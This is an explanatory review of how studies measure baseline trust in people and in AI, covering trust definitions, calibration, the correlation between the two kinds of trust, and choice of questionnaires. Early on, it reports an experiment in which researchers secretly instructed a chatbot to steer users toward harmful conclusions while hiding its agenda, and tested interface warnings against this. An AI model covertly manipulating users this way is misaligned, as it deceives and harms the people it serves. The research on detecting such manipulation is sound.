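# Baseline trust in people and in AI: how studies measure it before a task and what it shows

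## What baseline trust is and why it is measured before a task

Baseline trust is the trust a person has before encountering the system under study. Researchers who examine how people work with automation and artificial intelligence (AI) usually measure it with a short questionnaire at the start of a session. The questions cover trust in other people at large (general trust in people) and trust in AI or automated technology as a class (general trust in AI). Researchers use the answers to interpret what participants later say about a particular system or do with it.

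In a typical experiment from October 2026, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*) paid 488 adults in the United States to seek advice from an AI chatbot. Before the conversation, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with the statement "In general, I tend to trust others" and with a similar one about trusting AI to give them reliable and helpful information. The average ratings were 3.18 for people and 3.60 for AI. Participants also rated four statements about AI assistants in general on seven-point scales: that they give competent advice, that they have their users' interests in mind, that they are honest about what they are trying to do, and that the participant would be comfortable acting on their advice without double-checking it.

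Each participant then picked a topic, such as overwork or paid services for meeting people, and sent the chatbot seven to ten messages. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer them towards a harmful conclusion. For 238 participants, the interface began to flag the manipulation after the third reply, while the other 250 saw an ordinary chat window. Afterwards, everyone rated how reliable, capable, sincere and ethical the chatbot was, and said whether they planned to act on at least some of its advice.

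### Four things that people call trust

Everyday speech, and a good deal of the research literature, would call all of these answers "trust". They cover several different things.

*Propensity to trust* is a fairly stable personal tendency to trust a whole class of people or things. "I tend to trust others" is a one-question measure of it. *Perceived trustworthiness* is a judgment about one system, in this case how reliable, capable, sincere and ethical the chatbot seemed. This judgment can be badly wrong. Participants with the ordinary chat window rated the chatbot's sincerity 4.51 out of 7 on average, although it had been instructed to hide its agenda. *Intention to rely* is a plan to rely on a system, and the same participants averaged 4.24 out of 7 on the statement about acting on the chatbot's advice. *Reliance* is the act of following a system's advice or leaving a task to it. Smith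 and colleagues did not observe reliance, because they did not check whether participants later did what the chatbot suggested.

Other researchers do observe reliance. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people 30 problems each and had them choose, for each one, whether to answer it themselves or let an AI answer it.

A trust rating can be a poor guide to a choice of this kind. In an experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), trust in the system predicted how far the doctors moved towards the AI's advice, but it explained only 5.8% of the variation between them. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) give some reasons why the link is weak in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* A person may trust a system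 and still do the job alone because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious. Time pressure or conformity can also lead someone to follow advice they do not trust, which an observer cannot distinguish from trust.

### Two definitions of trust

Trust lies between judging that a system is trustworthy and relying on it, though the two standard definitions differ slightly on where.

The first definition comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party, where being vulnerable means having something to lose. The trusting person expects the other party to do something that matters to them, and accepts this vulnerability whether or not they can monitor or control the other party. The paper separates the willingness to take a risk from actually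 taking it, and both from cooperation. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they don't trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. The employee then risks very little, so their cooperation is weak evidence of trust.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude, willingness (as Mayer and colleagues use the word) is an intention, and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See object to treating trust as an intention because factors such as workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect what they intend and do. A measure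 of willingness would pick up these factors along with trust.

The definitions also differ on who or what a person can trust. Mayer and colleagues wrote about relationships with an identifiable party who seems to act with a will of their own, while Lee and See's "agent" can be a person or a piece of automation. This may partly explain a pattern in the literature. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that writers on automation mostly describe trust as an attitude, while writers on trust between people mostly describe it as willingness. Li and colleagues suspect the influence of theories of technology acceptance, in which attitudes drive intentions. The division is not strict, since Schlicker and colleagues use Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition for AI.

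How a study defines trust can change its results. Before the conversation, participants in Smith and colleagues' study averaged about 5.2 out of 7 on the statement that AI assistants give useful, competent advice. On the statement about acting without double-checking, which is much closer to a willingness to be vulnerable, the two groups averaged 3.29 and 3.47. The same people gave both answers within a few minutes, on the same scale. A researcher who reported only one of these answers as "general trust in AI" would describe the sample as trusting or wary depending on which one they reported.

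### From Rotter's general expectation to three layers

Both definitions concern trust in a particular party, but a baseline questionnaire measures trust without specifying one. The idea behind it is older than both definitions. In 1967 the psychologist Julian Rotter defined interpersonal trust as an expectancy that one can rely on what other people say, promise or write. In *Interpersonal trust, trustworthiness, and gullibility* (1980), he calls it a "generalized expectancy" and places it within social learning theory, which holds that people carry expectations from past situations into new ones.

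Mayer and colleagues point out that Rotter's definition sounds as if it were about a specific person, but the accompanying questionnaire is about people in general. One item is "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises." Another is about being cautious with strangers until they have shown that they deserve trust. Mayer and colleagues call this trait the propensity to trust. In their model, it influences how much someone trusts another party before any information about that party is available. This is a theoretical reason to measure trust before a task. If propensity matters at all, it should matter then, when the participant knows nothing yet about the system.

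Research on automation adopted the idea but changed the referent (the person, group or thing that a trust question names). An experiment with pharmacists, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2025), describes the propensity to trust machines as a tendency to trust machines in general rather than one particular machine. This change of referent needs its own evidence because, as Schlicker and colleagues warn, one cannot directly extrapolate from a disposition to trust humans to a disposition to trust machines. *Trust in AI Revisited* (2026) raises the same doubt about moving from automation to AI, and calls the borrowed frameworks largely theoretical and insufficiently validated.

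The most widely used of these frameworks is the three-layer model of Hoff and Bashir (2015), who reviewed 127 experiments on trust in automation from 2002 to 2013. They sorted the sources of variation into dispositional, situational and learned trust.

Dispositional trust is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation, regardless of the system. Zhang, who applies the model to automated vehicles, lists culture, age and gender among the influences on dispositional trust. Situational trust depends on how hard the task is, how much is at risk, and how busy or confident the person is at the time. Learned trust comes from experience and information, including what someone has heard about a system beforehand and what they see once they use it.

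Baseline questions are meant to measure dispositional trust, but they do not isolate it. More than half of the participants in Smith and colleagues' study used AI daily or almost daily. Their ratings of "AI assistants in general" must reflect much of what they have learned from the particular assistants they use. This is less of a problem with first-time users, but they are now hard to find.

### Calibration

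Whether a level of trust is good or bad depends on the system. Lee and See describe failures from both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

*Calibration* is the match between how dependable someone thinks a system is and how dependable it actually is. *Overtrust* means trusting a system more than its performance warrants, and *undertrust* means trusting it less. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust".

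Biswas and colleagues scripted the AI's answers in advance so that it was right on 30% of grammar-checking problems, 60% of trip-planning problems and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next problem right. Someone who answered 75 for all three tasks would overtrust the AI by 45 points on grammar and 15 on travel, and undertrust it by 15 on pictures. Someone who answered 55, 60 and 65, in the same order, would rank the tasks correctly and get the travel figure exactly right. But their trust would vary by only 10 points while the AI's accuracy varied by 60, which Lee and See call poor resolution.

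Performance can be subtracted from expectation only because both are on the same scale. An average of 3.60 on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" does not correspond to any percentage of correct answers. AI as a class also has no single accuracy to subtract.

### Reasons for taking a baseline

People differ in how much they trust the same machine. Biswas and colleagues measured each participant's propensity to trust automation on a five-point scale before the first task. For each additional point on the scale, participants' expectation of the AI's accuracy at the start of a task, before they had seen it attempt any of that task's problems, was 8.43 points higher on average. Two people two points apart on the scale would therefore differ by about 17 points, on average, in the accuracy they expect from the same AI, so they could not both be well calibrated. Without a baseline,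 a researcher might attribute the whole difference to something that happened during the task.

Merritt and Ilgen tested the same idea much earlier with an X-ray screening task. The idea does not hold for every outcome. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2026) found that propensity did not significantly predict the results and left it out of the final models. But the study examined how each pharmacist's trust changed from one trial to the next, and a trait may well affect people's initial trust without affecting how that trust changes.

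Groups can also differ before a study begins. Smith and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the two versions of the interface, which evens groups out on average but rarely makes them identical. On the statement that AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do, the group with the ordinary window started at an average of 5.03 and the group with the warnings at 4.83. At the end of the session, after the researchers had revealed the chatbot's hidden aim to everyone, the averages were 4.52 and 4.26. Of the final 0.26-point gap, 0.20 points were there before anybody had typed a message, so someone comparing only the final scores could wrongly attribute the whole gap to the warnings. The two groups' declines (0.51 and 0.57) did not differ significantly.

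The statement about users' best interests gave a different result. The groups started almost equal, at 4.60 and 4.61, and ended at 4.54 and 4.18. Here the warnings probably did lower people's trust in AI assistants generally, and the baseline makes that inference possible. A baseline matters even more in studies that compare existing groups, such as doctors and patients, because random assignment has not evened out the differences between them.

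Researchers also need a starting measurement to show that trust rose or fell. The pharmacists in the 2025 experiment rated their trust in the AI after each of 100 trials, which gives 99 changes. The effect of the first trial is missing because there was no earlier rating of that AI to subtract.

A baseline for general trust in AI cannot fully replace one for trust in a particular system. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 participants averaged 3.57 for general trust in AI before the study and 3.85 for trust in the study's own chatbot afterwards, a statistically significant difference. Participants therefore rated this chatbot 0.28 points higher on average than they had rated AI in general, but this does not show that anyone's trust in either one grew, because the two questionnaires were about different things. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for trust calibration, similarly measures dispositional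 trust in AI technology before the interaction and trust in the chatbot after it. Smith and colleagues avoided the problem for general trust by giving participants the same four statements twice.

The questions about other people also provide a comparison for the answers about AI. An average of 3.60 for AI is hard to interpret alone, because some respondents rate everything generously and some trust nearly everyone and everything. The same participants averaged 3.18 for people. Subtracting a person's general trust in people from their general trust in AI, on matching scales, gives that person's baseline gap. The average gap in this sample is 0.42 in favour of AI, though Smith and colleagues call the two levels comparable. The difference may be partly due to wording, since the AI statement was specifically about information and the statement about people was not.

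The yardstick is most useful where human advice is the realistic alternative to AI advice. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) had 295 people judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that supposedly came from either an AI or humans. Half of the guidance was wrong. Participants agreed with the AI guidance on an average of 48.4 faces and with the human guidance on 46.9, a difference that was not significant. The study also measured trust in people, with 17 questions, and attitudes to AI, with 20, but only after the faces. By then each participant had received 40 pieces of wrong guidance from one source or the other, which may have affected their answers, so the scores are not a baseline. Even if the questions had come first, comparing trust in people with trust in AI assumes that the two are distinct,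 and researchers disagree about whether they are two dispositions or one.

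## Whether trust in people and trust in AI are one disposition or two

If one tendency to trust lay behind both baselines, a researcher could measure either instead of both, and the baseline gap would be mostly measurement error. Researchers usually test whether there is one tendency or two by giving the same people questionnaires on trust in people and trust in AI, then correlating the scores. A correlation near 1 would mean that people who trust others more nearly always trust AI more. A correlation of 0 would mean that the two are unrelated, and a negative correlation would mean that people who distrust others tend to trust AI more.

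### Three theories

The *computers are social actors* framework, which Nass, Reeves and others developed in the 1990s, suggests that trust in people and trust in AI are one disposition. In this framework, people automatically apply social habits to machines, such as sorting them into social categories and treating them considerately. Someone who expects strangers to be honest should then expect something similar of a chatbot, so the correlation between the two kinds of trust should be clearly positive, and stronger for machines that resemble people.

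The *unique agent hypothesis* holds that people judge machines by a different scheme from the one they use for people. Molina and Sundar's *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2022), a study of content moderation, describes two beliefs that could belong to such a scheme. Some users apply a "positive machine heuristic", the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, while others apply a negative one, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgments. If people can hold either belief regardless of how much they trust other people, the correlation between trust in people and trust in AI should be near zero.

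Compensation theories predict a negative correlation between trust in people and trust in AI. On this account, people who find others biased or unreliable turn to AI because it seems more neutral or competent. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) calls this "deferred trust".

A correlation alone is not always enough to distinguish these theories. If some people extend their trust in people to AI, while others trust AI more because they trust people less, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation of zero, which the unique agent hypothesis also predicts.

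### The same questions about people and machines

Questionnaires about people and questionnaires about technology often differ in content, so a low correlation between them may reflect only the different questions. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (Scholz, Kraus and Miller, 2024) addressed this by asking the same questions about both. The researchers collected 609 questions from 52 existing questionnaires and discarded nearly half, many of which measured something other than a propensity to trust, such as enjoyment of a system. Four experts rated the rest, and the researchers wrote new ones to fill gaps. The final 47 statements each had one version about humans and one about "automated technological systems".

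The statements cover four facets. *Competence* is the belief that people or machines can do what one needs, *benevolence* is the belief that they mean well, and *integrity* is the belief that they follow ethical principles. *Trusting stance* is being willing to accept uncertainty and trust by default, and feeling good about doing so.

The participants came from a British online panel and took part in three waves between July and September 2021. The first wave covered personality, the second the two trust questionnaires, and the third two games and reactions to robots. The final sample of 669 people, with a mean age of 50.6, excluded those who failed attention checks, rushed or gave the same answer throughout.

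The median correlation between facets was .76 within the questionnaire about people and .78 within the one about technology, so someone who considered machines competent usually considered them well-meaning too. The median correlation between facets of different questionnaires was only .36. Scholz and colleagues then modelled each questionnaire as one general factor plus the four facets, and the two general factors correlated at .45. This *latent* correlation estimates how strongly the two tendencies are related after the model removes random error from the answers. The two tendencies share about 20% of their variation (.45 squared).

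The overlap is too large for two unrelated dispositions and far too small for a single one. Scholz and colleagues see trust in technology as a narrower trait that is based on general trust in people and changes with each person's experience of machines. The links with personality support this view. Agreeable and extraverted people scored higher on both kinds of trust. People who scored high on honesty and humility trusted other people more but did not trust technology more, while enthusiasm for technology was linked only to trust in technology. Technology trust scores were also fairly stable over about a year, as expected of a disposition.

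However, the matched wording may have inflated the correlation. Participants who read nearly the same sentence about humans and about machines in one session may repeat their answer, or at least use the scale the same way. Scholz and colleagues worded about a third of the statements negatively, which reduces the effect of a habit of agreeing but not of a habit of choosing the middle of the scale.

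For someone planning a study, it matters more that the technology questionnaire predicted two ratings of robots better than the one about people did. In the third wave, participants watched videos of under a minute in which two robots, the humanoid TIAGo and the animal-like Lio, introduced themselves. They then rated how trustworthy each robot was and whether they would use it.

Participants also played two hypothetical trust games, one with a stranger and one with an unfamiliar robot. In each game, they decided how much of an imaginary £10 to send to their partner. The amount sent would triple, and the partner could then return some of it. The researchers expected trust in people to be the better predictor for the stranger and trust in technology for the robot. Instead, both scores predicted the amounts sent, and neither was the better predictor for its own kind of partner.

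This result is only weak evidence for a single disposition, because no money changed hands and participants saw no picture of either partner. They may also have found it hard not to picture the imaginary robot as a person, since it decided how much money to give back. Across the robot ratings and the games, adding the technology score to a prediction based on trust in people explained a further 1 to 17% of the variation, depending on the outcome.

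The statements about goodwill raise a different doubt, which is whether people can answer them about machines. Scholz and colleagues asked participants this about the benevolence and integrity statements, and they judged about 35% of them unanswerable. Random answers to these would have made part of the technology score noise, but the answers followed the same pattern as those to the other statements. The researchers also repeated the analysis with only the six statements that at least three-quarters of participants found answerable, and reached the same conclusions. They recommend keeping the doubtful statements. Their final questionnaires have 14 statements each, with short versions of six, and the scores correlate at .96 and .92 with those from the full set.

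Kraus and colleagues had found a similar pattern for automated driving in 2021. Trust in people predicted the propensity to trust automation, but that propensity was more closely related to trust in automated driving than trust in people was. According to Grinschgl and Neubauer's summary of the model in *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* (2022), extraverted and agreeable people trusted others more, and people who trusted others more also trusted automated driving more. Affinity for technology was separately linked to greater trust in automated driving. Kraus worked on both this study and the British one, so the two are not fully independent.

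### A near-zero correlation in China

By contrast, Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated*, found that trust in people was almost uncorrelated with either of two measures of trust in AI. They studied 90 young men in China with a mean age of about 23. The men answered eight questions about trust in people from a standard personality inventory. For trust in AI, they rated the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" and said how much they trusted eight products.

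The researchers also scanned the men's brains. Trust in people was related to grey matter density in one set of regions, while trust in AI was not significantly related to it in any region. This adds little to the case for two dispositions, because the relationship for trust in people was small, accounting for about 6% of the variation, and finding a significant relationship for only one kind of trust does not show that the two relationships differ.

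The near-zero correlation in the questionnaires could be due to chance or to imprecise measurement. With 90 participants, an observed correlation of exactly 0 has a 95% confidence interval of about −.21 to .21, so it would be compatible with any population correlation in that range.

Imprecise measurement pulls correlations towards zero, because random errors in one score have nothing to do with random errors in the other. The usual formula is:

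observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of the first measure × consistency of the second)

Cronbach's alpha, the estimate of consistency, was .71 for trust in people and .93 for trust in the products. If the true correlation were .45, as in Britain, the expected observed correlation would be .45 × √(.71 × .93), or about .37. The *correction for measurement error* reverses this calculation, dividing the observed correlation by the square root, here about .81, to estimate the true one. An observed correlation of zero stays zero after the correction.

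A correlation of .37 lies well outside the interval. If .37 were the correct expectation, only about 2 in 10,000 samples of 90 would show a correlation of zero or less. Alpha can't be calculated for the single statement about trusting AI, because it measures agreement between several questions. But the statement's consistency would have to be as low as about .31 for a true correlation of .45 to shrink to .21.

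Noise alone therefore does not explain the conflict, but the sample might. Montag and colleagues used participants from a project on problematic gaming, all male, close in age and without a diagnosed psychiatric or neurological disorder. If such men vary less in their trust in people than adults in general do, the correlation will be weaker. However, their spread would need to be little more than half that of the wider population to bring .37 down to .21. Nationality is an unlikely explanation by itself, since *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (2026) reports positive correlations between trust in AI and every type of interpersonal trust in both Chinese and American participants.

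The choice of products may matter more. The men rated a self-driving car, two voice assistants, the social robot Pepper and four lifelike androids, so half of the score came from androids that few of them can have met. The British participants rated automated technology as a class. There was a slight positive trend for the androids that looked Asian, in the direction the social actors framework predicts, but it was not significant. The choice of products cannot fully explain the result either, because the general statement about trusting AI was also unrelated to trust in people.

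The questions about people and those about AI also differed in wording and response scale. This avoids the inflation that matched wording may cause, so the results could conflict partly because the British figure is too high.

Grinschgl and Neubauer also found a weak relationship in their own data, so it is evidently not limited to the 90 young men in the Chinese study. They measured interpersonal trust and general trust in AI in 467 people and found a nonsignificant correlation of .08 (95% interval about −.01 to .17). Even if their questionnaires were no more consistent than those in the Chinese study, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation only to about .10.

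### Whether distrust of people leads to trust in AI

A negative correlation would be more direct evidence of compensation than a weak positive correlation or none. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (Tang, Lu and You, 2026) found a correlation of −.42 between trust in people and trust in automation among 30 young male drivers in China, who rated their trust in automation before a simulated drive. Tang and colleagues suggest that people who rely heavily on others may see automation as distinctly non-human, in contrast to people.

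With 30 participants, the 95% interval runs from about −.68 to −.07, so the relationship could be strong or negligible. The drivers or the translated questionnaire may also be unusual, because more neurotic drivers trusted other people more (a correlation of .39), whereas earlier research that Montag and colleagues cite links trust to lower neuroticism.

In the deferred trust study, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas tried more deliberately to show compensation. They recruited 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university, 45 of them women. The students first rated their trust in AI, voice assistants, peers, adults and priests. They then read 30 scenarios on factual, emotional and moral matters, such as finding out when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on somebody, and had to choose one of the five advisers for each. They chose an adult 35% of the time, an AI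 chatbot 28% and a peer 25%.

The researchers picked three scenarios in which the AI was the most popular choice and trained a machine-learning model on each to predict which students would choose it. In all three models, students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the AI. The researchers interpret this as a transfer of trust from people to AI.

However, the three models predicted poorly. Their probabilities of ranking a student who chose the AI above one who did not were .61, .54 and .63, where .50 is chance. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas emphasise average precision, which was between .86 and .88, but this measure is high whenever most people choose the AI. The accuracy, precision and recall they report imply that about 80% of the students did so in each of these scenarios, so a model with no information about the students would score about .80.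 These figures also imply that each model was trained on only about 11 students who chose someone else.

The forced choice is a more basic problem. Each student's choices add up to 30, so every choice not given to a person must go to a machine. Suppose one student's liking for the advisers is 4 for adults, 3 for peers, 1 for priests, 3 for AI and 1 for voice assistants, and the student chooses each in proportion to that liking. The AI gets 3 choices in every 12, or 25%. Another student likes the machines just as much as the first does, but likes all three kinds of people half as much. The total falls from 12 to 8, so the AI gets 3 choices in every 8, or 37.5%.

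The second student distrusts people more and chooses AI more often, but trusts AI no more than the first student does. A group of such students would show the reported pattern even if trust in people and trust in AI were unrelated. A fourth model predicted which students were in the group that chose AI most, and it scored better, at .74. It has the same problem, because the researchers formed the group from the same forced choices. Correlating the students' separate ratings of AI with their ratings of people would avoid the problem, since a student can rate priests low without having to rate AI high.

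A second study by the same researchers, *A race to belief* (2025), keeps the either/or format. For each of 30 scenarios, 102 students moved a slider between an AI at one end and a human at the other. The researchers fitted a model that treats each decision as evidence gradually building up towards one of two options. Evidence built up towards the AI for factual questions and towards the human for social ones. The estimated starting point was .52, on a scale where .50 favours neither option.

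The students as a group therefore had almost no general leaning before they read a scenario, and their choices depended mostly on the type of question. The model allowed students to differ in how evidence built up and how cautious they were, but not in where they started. It therefore cannot show whether students who distrusted people began closer to the AI, so the result does not refute compensation. The AI also always appeared on the left, so any preference for one side of the screen would have affected the estimate of the starting point.

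Molina and Sundar's study gives better support for compensation, because its result does not depend on participants choosing from a list of advisers. Penn State, where Sundar works, reports that people who trusted other humans less trusted an AI's classification of online content more. Sundar thinks these users saw machines as accurate, objective and free from ideological bias. Experienced users of information technology trusted the AI less. Compensation is more likely to appear in content moderation because many people worry that human moderators are politically biased. Someone who prefers an AI for that task may not trust AI more in general.

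### Larger surveys

Two surveys from September 2026 have enough participants to detect small effects, and they found opposite relationships between trust in people and trust in AI. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, surveyed 923 adults in German-speaking Switzerland. They predicted that people who trust others more would trust AI less, because they would see less need to replace human decision-makers. Their statistical model included general trust in people, confidence that society will cope with future problems, and trust in the companies and authorities responsible for AI. The last two were associated with higher trust in AI. General trust in people had a small negative relationship with trust in AI, as predicted.

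The negative sign applies only when the other two kinds of trust are held constant, and holding them constant can reverse the direction of a weak relationship. In a hypothetical example, trust in people correlates at .10 with trust in AI and at .35 with trust in the authorities, and trust in the authorities correlates at .40 with trust in AI. With trust in the authorities held constant, the relationship between trust in people and trust in AI is (.10 − .35 × .40) ÷ (1 − .35²), or about −.05. People who trust others more would still trust AI slightly more on average. They would trust it slightly less only when compared with people who trust the authorities equally. The plain correlation is the relevant figure for deciding whether two baselines overlap.

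Participants in the survey who distrusted people scored higher on trust in AI, but also on distrust of AI, meaning that they agreed more with statements such as "AI can intentionally do bad things". This fits poorly with compensation, which would predict less distrust of AI. Michel and Siegrist suggest that these participants suspected humans of programming AI to do harm.

Another possible explanation is that some participants tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Michel and Siegrist quote two statements from their questionnaire on trust in people, and both express distrust, for example "You can't trust strangers anymore". A participant who agrees with most statements would therefore seem to distrust people and to both trust and distrust AI.

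Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, found a positive relationship between trust in people and trust in AI in both Japan and the United Kingdom. In November 2024, they surveyed 2,195 adults in Japan and 1,040 in the UK, with one question about trusting most people and one about trusting artificial intelligence, both on seven-point scales. Each additional point of trust in people was associated with 0.110 more points of trust in AI in Japan and 0.097 in the UK. They controlled for trust in the government and in university scientists, age, sex, education, political orientation, household finances and willingness to take risks.

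Expressing these figures in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, makes them comparable to correlations. In Japan, the standard deviation was 1.53 for trust in people and 1.24 for trust in AI, so the relationship is 0.110 × 1.53 ÷ 1.24, or about .14. In the UK, it is about .11. Answers to single questions contain a good deal of random error, so the underlying relationships may be somewhat stronger.

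Controlling for trust in institutions may have turned the relationship negative in Switzerland, but it did not do so here. One possible reason is that Pickering and colleagues asked about trust in government and scientists in general, while the Swiss questions were about trust in AI providers and regulators, which is much closer to trust in AI itself.

Trust in university scientists was a stronger predictor than trust in people in general, at about .29 in Japan and .15 in the UK in the same units. Some of the trust that carries over to AI may therefore come from trust in the experts and institutions behind it, which a questionnaire about strangers would not measure. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) adds a smaller piece of evidence that trust carries over. Trust in people outside one's own group correlated positively with both emotional trust in generative AI and trust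 in its competence.

The evidence favours treating trust in people and trust in AI as two dispositions with a modest positive overlap. The clearest negative associations between them come from a very small sample, a forced choice, a single kind of task and a model that holds closely related attitudes constant. Distrust of people may still raise trust in AI where people see human judgment as biased, but this effect does not seem strong enough to dominate general attitudes to AI.

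Even the British correlation of .45 is too low for one baseline to replace the other. Using trust in people to predict each participant's trust in AI would make the typical error only 11% smaller than assigning everyone the average. With Grinschgl and Neubauer's .08, the improvement would be less than 1%. A study of a single AI system with room for only one baseline should therefore ask about AI or automated technology. Questions about people are necessary when the study compares AI with human advisers or calculates a baseline gap.

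## Choosing the baseline questions and when to ask them

A trust question has to name someone or something to trust. Researchers should decide who or what that is before choosing a questionnaire, because even a well-tested one is of little use if it is about the wrong people or machines.

### Most people, strangers or experts

The best-known survey question on trust in people asks respondents to choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". The General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey both include it. But a person can agree with both answers. Someone may believe that 95 people in 100 are honest and still be careful with all of them, because any of the other five could empty a bank account.

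"Most people" also leaves respondents to decide whom to picture. Some may think of neighbours and colleagues, others of passengers on a night train. A question about strangers is clearer, but answers to it also reflect fear of crime, which has little to do with taking advice.

Experts are a better comparison when the AI under study does an expert's work. A patient who doubts an AI's reading of an X-ray, for example, would turn to a radiologist. In Pickering and colleagues' surveys, trust in university scientists predicted trust in AI better than trust in most people did. But trust in experts includes trust in the universities, licences and employers behind them, so it does not measure general trust in people. A researcher who needs both measures can keep the questions about most people and add one about the relevant profession.

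Some questionnaires ask about trust in several different kinds of people. Roger Mayer and James Davis, who helped develop the 1995 model of trust, published a propensity scale in 1999 with statements about strangers, experts, salespeople and repair workers, among others. Someone who is wary of strangers but respects experts gets a middling score, and so does someone who trusts everybody moderately.

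### What respondents take "AI" to mean

Baseline questions about technology usually refer to machines, automation, AI or chatbots, and each term brings different things to mind. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes a questionnaire from 1993 about everyday automated devices such as cash machines. A cash machine does one fixed job, and its mistakes show up on a bank statement, so trust in cash machines may be a poor predictor of trust in a system that gives medical advice.

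The examples in a questionnaire's introduction can shift the meaning just as much. Suppose someone would rate their trust in a robot vacuum cleaner at 6 out of 7, the voice assistant Siri at 4 and a current language model at 3. At worst, the vacuum cleaner misses a corner. When Siri mishears, the user notices at once. The language model can do far more than either, but it can also give a fluent wrong answer that the user cannot spot. This person's "general trust in AI" may come out near 6 if the introduction mentions only the vacuum cleaner and near 3 if it mentions only the language model, even though their opinions are the same in both cases.

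Leaving out examples does not solve the problem, because respondents then think of their own. Researchers can at least find out which ones by asking an open question, such as "Which systems were you thinking of?" Asking it after the ratings keeps it from affecting them.

This is also why an AI baseline from a few years ago may not apply now. Scholz and colleagues collected their British answers in the summer of 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The eight products in Montag and colleagues' study included voice assistants and androids but no chatbot based on a language model. By October 2026, more than half of Smith and colleagues' participants were using AI daily or almost daily. If the average answer to "I trust artificial intelligence" has risen since 2021, people may trust the same things more, or they may be rating different things. A researcher therefore needs a comparison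 group from the same period rather than a published average from 2021.

Some newer questionnaires name a more specific technology. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* introduces the PT-LLM-8, which asks about large language models and has an internal consistency of .90. Naming language models keeps people from answering about other technology, such as vacuum cleaners, but the models change from year to year, so readers still need to know when the answers were collected.

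### The questionnaires compared

Many researchers write their own trust questions. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the field and identified 30 kinds of measure, of which home-made questionnaires were the most common. Most of these had a single question. Results from home-made questions are hard to compare across studies, so Kohn and colleagues recommend using an established questionnaire, or at least taking single questions from one.

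The table compares the main candidates for a baseline. The figures for two of them come from *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath et al., 2025), which reports four studies that used both.

| Questionnaire | Example | Items | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question on people | "most people can be trusted" | 1 | Not available for one item |
| Trust facet of the NEO personality inventory | "I tend to be cynical and skeptical of others' intentions" (reverse-scored) | 8 | .71 (Montag and colleagues) |
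| Mayer and Davis, propensity | "Most experts tell the truth about the limits of their knowledge" | 8 | .55 and .66 in the original study |
| Frazier and colleagues, propensity to trust people | "My tendency to trust others is high" | 4 | .88 to .98 (McGrath and colleagues) |
| Merritt and colleagues, propensity to trust machines | "My tendency to trust machines is high" | 6 | .90 to .91 (McGrath and colleagues) |
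| Körber, propensity items | "Automated systems generally work well" | 3 | "good to excellent" |
| Single statement on AI | "I trust artificial intelligence" | 1 | Not available for one item |

Internal consistency depends on how many items there are and how strongly they correlate. If *k* is the number of items and *r* their average correlation, then approximately:

alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

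Merritt's six items have an alpha of .90, which implies an average correlation of .60 between items. By the same formula, three such items would have a consistency of .82 and a single one .60. Lower consistency weakens the baseline's observed correlation with other measures. If the true correlation between general trust in machines and a perfectly measured outcome were .45, a study would find about .43 with all six items and .35 with one. Using three items instead of one recovers most of the difference and adds perhaps ten seconds per participant.

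But a high alpha is not always a good sign. Four statements that say nearly the same thing will get almost identical answers, which may explain the alpha of .98 that McGrath and colleagues found in one sample for the scale about people. The statements in Mayer and Davis's scale cover more of what "trusting people" might mean, but they correlate so weakly that the total score contains a lot of error. Of the questionnaires about people, the NEO facet is a reasonable compromise, although it measures a personality trait and has no counterpart about machines.

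Frazier's and Merritt's scales are easier to pair because they share a statement about a tendency to trust, worded for other people in Frazier's and for machines in Merritt's. Not all of their other items match, so Scholz and colleagues' questionnaires, which use the same statements throughout, are better for a study that needs to measure a baseline gap.

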